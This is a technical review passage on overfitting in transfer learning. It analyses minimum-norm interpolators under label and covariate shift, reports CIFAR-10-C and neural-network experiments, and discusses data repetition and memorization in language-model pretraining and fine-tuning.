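Adding one example to an interpolator shows why. If the current model misses the new label by r, the shortest correction points along the part of the new input that lies outside the span of the earlier inputs. That part has squared length of about d, so the correction's squared length is about r²/d. Noise alone makes r² about σ²p/d on average, so the new example adds about σ²p/d² to the error. It also recovers 1/p of the signal, regardless of d. With 100 source examples, the next one adds 0.004 in noise and recovers 0.008 of signal. With 400, it still recovers 0.008 but adds 0.06, because little of a new input now lies outside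 the span and the model needs a large coefficient change to fit the label.

At M = 500 the sample size reaches p and the formula diverges. Beyond that, ordinary least squares on the pooled sample no longer fits every label, and the error falls again. It drops below the target-only error at roughly M = 690 and is about 2.1 at M = 1,000. The source data contain useful information at every M, but between 295 and 690 source examples, fitting or nearly fitting their noise raises the error more than that information lowers it.

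The range of source sample sizes for which pooling helps shrinks quickly as the labels get noisier. If ‖θ_T‖² = 2 and the change keeps the same relative size, pooling helps only up to 25 source examples. If ‖θ_T‖² = 1, pooling never helps an interpolator in this setting, although the target-only model is then no better than predicting zero.

### Choosing the sample sizes

For a fixed number of source examples, the error formula gives the best number of target examples to pool with them. Let SNR = ‖θ_T‖²/σ² be the signal-to-noise ratio and SSR = ‖g‖²/‖θ_T‖² the shift-to-signal ratio. The best number is

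N = p − M − √(p²/SNR + M(p − M)·SSR),

or zero if this is negative. (The published statement gives this as the value of N/p, but it is N itself.) In the example, the best N is about 214 for M = 100 and zero for M = 300. With 300 source examples, the pooled error is 4.0 without any target data and 4.4 with 100 target examples. Discarding source examples is the better remedy here, since 180 of them pooled with all 100 target examples give 3.94.

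Song and colleagues estimate both ratios from the data. They fit a bias-corrected lasso (regression with a penalty on absolute coefficients) to each sample separately. They then subtract the estimated noise from the squared lengths of the fitted coefficients and of the difference between the two fits. One can use these estimates to decide whether to pool the samples before fitting the interpolator. The estimates are consistent in large samples, but Song and colleagues have not analyzed how well the resulting choice of N works in small samples.

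They also study a method that moves the peak to a larger M. It first fits a model to the source data and a few target examples, then corrects it with ridge regression on the remaining target examples. Holding back 95 of 100 target examples for the correction moves the first stage's threshold from M = 500 to M = 595. In simulations, pooling all the data was better for small M, while the corrected model stayed stable up to a larger M. Because the correction uses a positive penalty, the final model doesn't fit the target labels exactly.

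### Pooling under covariate shift

Now let the coefficients stay the same and let the source and target variances, λ_i and λ̃_i, differ along shared eigenvectors. Song and colleagues' equations for the limit rearrange into a form close to the one for a single sample. The pooled interpolator misses a share

q_i = 1/(1 + Mλ_i/s_S + Nλ̃_i/s_T), where s_S = ∑ λ_iq_i and s_T = ∑ λ̃_iq_i,

of the i-th coefficient. Each sample has its own implicit penalty, s_S or s_T. If E_S and E_T are the pooled model's excess risks on the source and the target, then

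E_T = ∑ λ̃_iq_i² [θ_i² + Mλ_i(σ² + E_S)/s_S² + Nλ̃_i(σ² + E_T)/s_T²].

Replacing the λ̃_i in front of q_i² with λ_i gives the equation for E_S. The theorem assumes that all variances stay between fixed positive limits, so it does not cover the running example.

A covariate shift can make source data more useful than target data would be. Suppose the target has variance 1 in every direction, while the source has variance κ > 1 in half of the directions and 1/κ in the rest. Song and colleagues prove that a larger κ lowers the pooled error when M is below p/2 and raises it when M is above p/2. In the example with p = 600 and N = 100, increasing κ from 1 to 4 lowers the noise error from 0.50 to 0.39 with 100 source examples. With 400 source examples, the same increase in κ raises the noise error from 5.0 to 6.7.

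The number of strong directions explains the threshold. With up to p/2 source examples, the model can fit the noise using only the strong half of the directions, where small coefficients are enough. With more examples, it must fit some of the noise along weak directions, which takes large coefficients.

The published result is stated without any restriction on θ, but it holds only if the signal is spread evenly over both halves. If all the signal lies in the weak half, the source data contain less information about it, and κ = 4 raises the total error from 3.8 to 4.3 when ‖θ‖² = 5, σ² = 1 and there are 100 source examples.

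There is no comparably simple rule for when pooling beats the target-only interpolator under covariate shift, so Song and colleagues had to compare the two numerically.

### Staying close to the source model

The error of θ̂_close is easier to analyze, because its coefficients miss θ_T by

(I − H)(θ̂_S − θ_T) + X_Tᵀ(X_TX_Tᵀ)⁻¹ε_T,

where ε_T is the noise in the target labels. The target sample erases the source model's error inside its span and replaces it with target noise. For Gaussian inputs with variance 1 in every direction, the exact average of Kim and colleagues can be written as

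target excess risk = (1 − N/p)E_0 + σ²N/(p − N − 1),

where E_0 = (1 − M/p)‖θ_T‖² + (M/p)‖g‖² + σ²M/(p − M − 1) is the source-trained model's error on the target. Using the source model improves on target-only interpolation exactly when SSR < 1 and

SNR·(1 − SSR) > p/(p − M − 1).

The best number of source examples is

M = p − 1 − √(p(p − 1)/(SNR·(1 − SSR))),

provided that this is at least 1. In the example it is about 299, which gives an error of 3.54, compared with 3.94 for the best pooled model. Negative transfer begins at about 449 source examples instead of 295. The peak comes later because the source model has to fit only M labels, so its threshold is at M = p and not at M + N = p. The two samples also never have to agree, since the second step overrules the first wherever they conflict.

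But fitting the target labels exactly raises the error when the source model is already good. By the formula, this happens whenever E_0 is below σ²p/(p − N − 1), which is 1.2 in the example. With equal variances, E_0 can be that low only when the signal is barely stronger than the noise, whereas in the benign regime a source model can easily be that accurate.

Kim and colleagues prove a lower bound that covers this regime. Whatever the number of source examples, the excess risk of θ̂_close is at least a constant times

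σ²(k/N + N/R_k),

with k and R_k computed from the target covariance. This is the variance of the target-only interpolator. Consider the running example's distribution for n = 10,000 and k = 5, with no shift at all. An interpolator trained on 10,000 source examples has a noise error of about 0.0006σ². Moving it to fit 1,000 target labels exactly raises this to about 0.004σ², because those labels alone now determine most of each major coefficient. Pooling all 11,000 examples leaves it at about 0.0006σ².

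### Bounds for unequal variances

The upper bounds of Kim and colleagues allow the coefficients and covariances to change together, and the source and target covariances may have different eigenvectors. The bounds require each sample to permit benign overfitting on its own distribution and Σ_TΣ_S⁻¹ to have bounded norm. With shared eigenvectors, the second condition bounds every ratio λ̃_i/λ_i, which rules out large target variance in directions where the source data barely varied.

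Let ψ_T = √(r_0/N) + r_0/N, where r_0 is the total target variance divided by the largest one, and define ψ_S in the same way from the source covariance and M. Up to constants, and leaving out terms for the probability of failure, the bias is at most

ψ_T‖Σ_T‖‖g‖² + ψ_S‖Σ_S‖‖θ_T‖².

The first term vanishes as N grows, so enough target data correct any fixed change in the coefficients. The second vanishes as M grows. The noise that the source labels add is at most of order

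σ²(k/M + M/R_k) · ψ_T‖Σ_T‖/λ_p,

where k and R_k now describe the source and λ_p is the smallest source variance.

Dividing by λ_p makes this last bound very loose. In the running example with M = N = n, the bound grows like n^(1/4), while the noise that the source labels add is of order 1/n. The bias bound goes to zero, but only like n^(−1/4). Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the factor 1/λ_p may loosen the bound and leave a sharper one to later work.

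### Free-lunch shifts

Some covariate shifts improve θ̂_close. Kim and colleagues call a shift a free lunch if every source variance is α > 1 times the corresponding target variance, so that Σ_S = αΣ_T. The bias is then the same as without a shift, and the added source noise is α times smaller.

Dividing the source inputs and labels by √α doesn't change which coefficients fit them, but it gives the source sample the target covariance and label noise of variance σ²/α. When α is above 1, the shift therefore has the same effect as cleaner source labels, so it helps the pooled interpolator too. If α is below 1, the source labels are effectively noisier and the added noise grows.

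A free-lunch shift also increases the best number of source examples to use. In the example with p = 600, setting α = 2 raises this number from 299 to about 387 and lowers the error from 3.54 to about 2.98.

If only a leading group of eigenvectors matches, the bound on the added source noise still falls by a factor of α, and the bound on the bias changes by at most a constant factor that doesn't depend on α. For some benign covariances, this group is much smaller than both N and p. These upper bounds are loose, so they give weaker evidence than the exact result for Σ_S = αΣ_T.

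### Experiments with several sources

Kim and colleagues extend the method to several sources. They fit one θ̂_close per source and use five-fold cross-validation on the target data to drop sources that seem to make predictions worse. They then average the remaining models, giving more weight to those with lower validation error. Each of these models fits the target labels exactly and the weights add up to one, so the average also fits them exactly.

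The first experiments used 25 target examples and three sources of 75 examples each, with p between 300 and 1,000. The noise variance was 1, ‖θ_T‖² was 500, and results were averaged over 50 runs. When only the coefficients changed, every single-source model beat the target-only interpolator, even with an SSR of 0.6, and the weighted average did better still. Pooling failed badly because it had to fit all 250 examples with one vector. At an SSR of 0.6, the change in coefficients has squared length 300, so the disagreement between samples was far larger than the label noise. The lower bound for θ̂_close suggests that pooling could be the better method when there is no shift.

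When the source variances and all the eigenvectors changed as well, one of the three sources caused negative transfer. Cross-validation filtered it out, and the weighted average had the lowest error of all the methods tested, including one-pass pretraining and fine-tuning. After Kim and colleagues scaled up the source variances to create a free-lunch shift, interpolation with the harmful source performed about as well as target-only interpolation.

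A second set of experiments used equal variances, 50 target examples and ‖θ_T‖² = 10. A source with 50 examples and an SSR of 0.4 helped only slightly. At p = 600, the exact formula gives an error of 8.9 with this source and 9.3 without it. The best sample size for a source with that SSR is about 354, which would lower the error to 7.3.

Kim and colleagues leave open whether cross-validation reliably selects the helpful sources, and with 25 target examples, each fold contains only five.

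## What experiments on images and neural networks show

Most of the support for the linear theory so far comes from formulas and synthetic Gaussian data. Mallinar and colleagues (2024) also tested their account of beneficial and malignant shifts on neural networks and on photographs, whose labels don't follow a linear model.

### Linear classifiers on blurred and noisy photographs

The experiment used the dog and truck images from CIFAR-10, represented each image as p = 3,072 numbers and fitted the minimum-norm interpolator to labels of 0 and 1. The training sets had 500, 1,000 or 2,000 images, with up to half of the labels flipped at random. The test images came from CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with standard corruptions at five levels of severity.

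Accuracy improved with increasing Gaussian blur, which lowers the input variances, and fell with Gaussian noise, which adds variance in the minor directions. Mallinar and colleagues picked these two corruptions, out of more than a dozen, because their variances resembled those of a beneficial and a malignant shift. The test therefore shows that the theory can rank two very different shifts, but not that it can rank corruptions in general.

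A classifier can do better on blurred images than on sharp ones because blurring reduces the effect of coefficients that absorb label errors. A blur is a linear filter B, and (Bx)ᵀθ̂ = xᵀ(Bᵀθ̂), so testing the classifier on blurred images is equivalent to testing a smoothed classifier on the original ones (apart from the rounding of pixel values). Smoothing shrinks the coefficients for fine detail. Photographs vary little in fine detail, so an exact fit needs large coefficients there to absorb label errors.

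The effect of pixel noise is just as direct. Independent noise of variance τ in every pixel adds τ‖θ̂‖² to the variance of the classifier's score. Each extra training image is one more constraint on the shortest exact fit and can only make it longer, so noise should do more damage to an interpolator trained on more images. The results at the middle severity, without flipped labels, agree:

| Training images | Excess error on blurred images | Excess error on noisy images |
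|---|---|---|
| 500 | 25.2% | 31.3% |
| 2,000 | 30.3% | 46.7% |

Quadrupling the data made the interpolator worse on both targets, because 2,000 examples are much closer to the peak at n = p.

With 5,000 to 10,000 images, least squares no longer interpolated, and more data helped again. On noisy images, however, these classifiers did little better than guessing. The least-squares coefficients for the faintest details in a photograph are extremely noisy, and no implicit penalty shrinks them. An exact fit to 500 images was therefore more robust to pixel noise than an inexact fit to 10 to 20 times as many.

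### Blur and noise together

The predictions for mild and severe overparameterization differ only when the major and minor variances move in opposite directions, so tests with blur alone or noise alone can't distinguish the two. Mallinar and colleagues applied both blur and noise to the test images, which lowered the major variances and raised the minor ones. In a second test, they blurred the images and then added noise along only the 200 directions of highest variance, which raised the major variances and lowered the minor ones.

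| Change in the test images | n = 500 | n = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Major variances lower, minor ones higher | Error falls | Error rises |
| Major variances higher, minor ones lower | Error rises | Error falls |

One passage in the paper calls 500 images the mild case of overparameterization and 2,000 the severe case, but the paper's definition and figure captions imply the opposite. The regime depends on the ratio of n/R_k to k/n, where n is the number of images. With k fixed, going from 500 to 2,000 images multiplies n/R_k by four and divides k/n by four, so the ratio rises 16-fold and overparameterization becomes milder. If 2,000 images is the mild case, all four results match the theory. With 2,000 images, even a filter combination that added only a little variance in the minor directions raised the error.

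The bottom right result is the most surprising, because the target has more total variance than the source but is still easier. It is encouraging that the results agree with the theory even though the experiment breaks many of its assumptions. The experiment measures classification error, the true relation isn't linear, and the filters need not preserve the source eigenvectors. However, the evidence comes from only one pair of classes, and the second test used an artificial corruption built to match the theory.

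### Neural networks with many inputs or few

Mallinar and colleagues went back to synthetic data to test neural networks, where they could vary the input dimension and the number of parameters separately. They trained fully connected ReLU networks with three hidden layers on n = 200 examples until the mean squared error on the training labels was below 0.000005. The inputs had 20 or 2,000 dimensions, and each hidden layer had 512 or 2,048 units. The labels were a linear function of the inputs plus noise with variance between 0.5 and 2.

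The source variances were i⁻¹ ln⁻³(i + 1). One target changed the exponent on the logarithm to −4, which raises the variance of the first direction by 44% and lowers all the others. The other target changed it to −2, which lowers the variance of the first direction and raises the rest. Under the linear theory, the first target should be beneficial and the second malignant.

With 2,000 inputs, error was lowest on the beneficial target, higher on the source and highest on the malignant target, as predicted. With 20 inputs, error was higher on both targets than on the source, although it was still lower on the "beneficial" target than on the malignant one. The number of hidden units did not change either pattern. A second set of runs, with n = 400 and 200 or 4,000 inputs, gave the same result for a target with major variances doubled and minor variances cut to a tenth.

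A small input dimension doesn't by itself explain the failure. Ordinary least squares on the same 20 inputs has a noise error proportional to ∑ λ̃_i/λ_i, which would halve on the first target and more than double on the second. The network differs because it fits 200 noisy labels exactly, which no linear function of 20 inputs can do. The fitted noise therefore ends up in nonlinear features whose variance the input covariance doesn't describe. A 44% rise in the variance of a Gaussian coordinate doubles its fourth moment and triples its sixth. The first direction carries about 80% of the source variance here, so a shift that is mild for a linear function may be large for a nonlinear one. This is probably why the target stopped being beneficial.

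When the input dimension p is much larger than the number of training examples n, a network can fit the training data with a much less curved decision boundary. Frei and colleagues showed in 2022 that gradient descent on two-layer networks then tends towards a linear decision boundary, regardless of the number of hidden units.

The last experiment used a ResNet-18, a convolutional image classifier with about 11.7 million parameters, on all ten classes and 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Mallinar and colleagues flipped between 10% and 90% of the labels and trained without weight decay or data augmentation so that the network could fit the flipped labels. The network had about 230 parameters per image but only one input dimension per 16 images. It behaved like the networks with 20 inputs. Blur and noise both raised the error, noise more than blur.

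Image models are often more accurate under motion blur than under Gaussian noise, and this isn't specific to models that fit their training data exactly. *HOLE* (2025) reports that a vision transformer classified 93.8% of CIFAR-10-C images correctly under the weakest motion blur and 88.7% under the weakest Gaussian noise.

### Image models in use

The experiments suggest that a network follows the linear theory when its input dimension exceeds the number of training examples. Image classifiers rarely meet that condition, and recent theory gives little reason to expect benign overfitting without it. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* studies functions of fixed input dimension that fit every noisy label while being almost as smooth as possible. For a range of smoothness measures, the excess risk of these functions stays above a positive constant however much data there is.

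In p dimensions, n examples are typically about n^(−1/p) apart. A smooth function that passes through a wrong label can't return to the correct value immediately, so it is wrong in a ball around that point whose radius is a fixed fraction of this distance. Each ball's volume is proportional to 1/n and the number of wrong labels is proportional to n, so the balls fill a share of the input space that doesn't depend on n.

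A covariate shift can't remove this error unless the target avoids some of the regions that the source covers. If the ratio of target to source density is at least w everywhere, the target excess risk is at least w times the source excess risk. But the result depends on smoothness. *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization* (2025) obtains benign overfitting in fixed dimension, but with a specially designed starting point, not ordinary training.

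Tempered overfitting seems to describe ordinary networks better than benign overfitting does. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024) proves it for deep networks with binary weights, without requiring a very high or very low input dimension. Memorizing which labels are wrong takes roughly H(ε) weights per example, where ε is the share of wrong labels and H is the binary entropy. With 10% wrong labels, that is about half a weight per example. *Deep lifts* (2026) studies regression in which an adversary can alter a share ε of the labels, and its error bound levels off at about ε times the network's width. Neither result covers a change of input distribution.

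The linear experiments give some idea of how a shift affects tempered overfitting. Mallinar and colleagues repeated their simulations with n = 50, k = 10 and source variances of i⁻², which make overfitting tempered. The target with doubled major variances and reduced minor ones was beneficial, as before, but it never became malignant as p grew to 2,000. For these variances R_k never exceeds 32, so n/R_k stays above 1.5 while k/n is only 0.2, and adding dimensions never leads to severe overparameterization.

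How a network stores wrong labels may matter as much as how many it stores. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks on arithmetic problems with some wrong answers. The networks learned a general solution internally, but fitting the wrong answers partly suppressed it in the output. Larger networks tended to generalize better when trained with suitable settings. *Reason to Rote* (2025) finds something similar in language models, which memorized wrong answers by slightly shifting the activity of neurons that already served the general solution. Both findings resemble the linear picture of a sensible fit plus a correction, but they don't establish that the correction stays small on unfamiliar inputs.

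Sanyal and colleagues found a negative correlation between source and target accuracy on satellite images, which is the clearest evidence that higher source accuracy may not improve target accuracy. But their experiment had both a misleading regional cue and 50% label noise, far more noise than most curated datasets contain.

### Language models during pretraining

Large language models are even further from the theory, because pretraining usually ends well before they fit the training data exactly. According to *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026), developers trained most early models on each document only once. That is closer to a single pass of stochastic gradient descent than to interpolation.

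Training on the same text more than once is becoming more common as computing power grows faster than the supply of new text. OLMo-3's developers capped repetition at four to seven passes, depending on the type of text, and Phi-4's developers reported gains from up to 12 passes over synthetic data. Even 12 passes are probably too few for an exact fit. In fine-tuning experiments with a few thousand examples, described below, a model still got 16% of the training tokens wrong after four passes and needed about 32 to get them all right.

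How many times training data can be repeated before it does harm depends on scale. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) finds that larger models overfit sooner when the amount of training data is fixed, but that the best number of repetitions rises when the data grows in proportion to model size. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion from multi-pass linear regression and pretraining runs. By contrast, *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that plain repetition of a fixed corpus soon stops helping and then makes the model worse.

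A model can also memorize part of a corpus and not the rest. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026), repeated documents always made up 10% of the training text, and only the number of repeats varied. Loss was highest at an intermediate number of repeats, where the largest model did no better than one trained without repeats using two-thirds of the computing power. A likely reason is that a tiny set of documents repeated many times contains little noise to memorize, while the model sees a large set too few times to fit it closely. A linear regression model in the same paper shows a similar pattern.

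### Fine-tuning until the model has memorized its data

Large models come closest to interpolation when they are fine-tuned on a small dataset. Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-3.1-8B on worked solutions to mathematics problems and compared it after three and ten passes through the data. On the GSM8K test, which is close to the training data, accuracy was 75.6% after three passes and 76.4% after ten, although the longer-trained model assigned the reference solutions far lower probability. On six less similar tests, average accuracy fell from 60.2% to 58.1%. Starting the model's answer with a harmless phrase such as "let's tackle this step by step" lowered accuracy by an average of 1.5 points after three passes and 4 points after ten.

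This fits the linear result that two models can perform similarly on the source distribution but differently on the target, though the effect is small and uneven. Two of the six tests account for more than three-quarters of the drop. On one of them, a set of multiple-choice science questions, both models scored below the 25% expected from guessing, so the fall from 17.9% to 12.0% may reflect answer formats more than reasoning.

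Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that memorizing the training data can accompany large gains in test accuracy. They fine-tuned Olmo3-7B on long reasoning examples for 51,200 updates in each run, then tested it on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. One pass over 51,200 examples gave an average accuracy of 17%. Thirty-two passes over 1,600 examples gave 39%, even though the model had memorized every training token by then and its loss on held-out examples was rising.

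These gains don't show that fitting label noise is harmless, because much of the improvement seems to come from models learning to finish their answers. Models trained for one pass completed only 24% of their answers, compared with about 89% after 32 passes, and an unfinished answer can't be correct. Models trained only on reasoning that ended in a wrong answer did about as well as those trained on correct reasoning, perhaps because the wrong answers came from harder problems. But such errors are very different from independent random noise added to each label.

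The gains stopped once memorization was complete. Olmo3-7B's accuracy stayed at about 38% up to 128 passes. The smaller Qwen3-4B's accuracy peaked at 29% after eight passes, when the model predicted 96% of the training tokens correctly, and fell to 12% after 128 passes.
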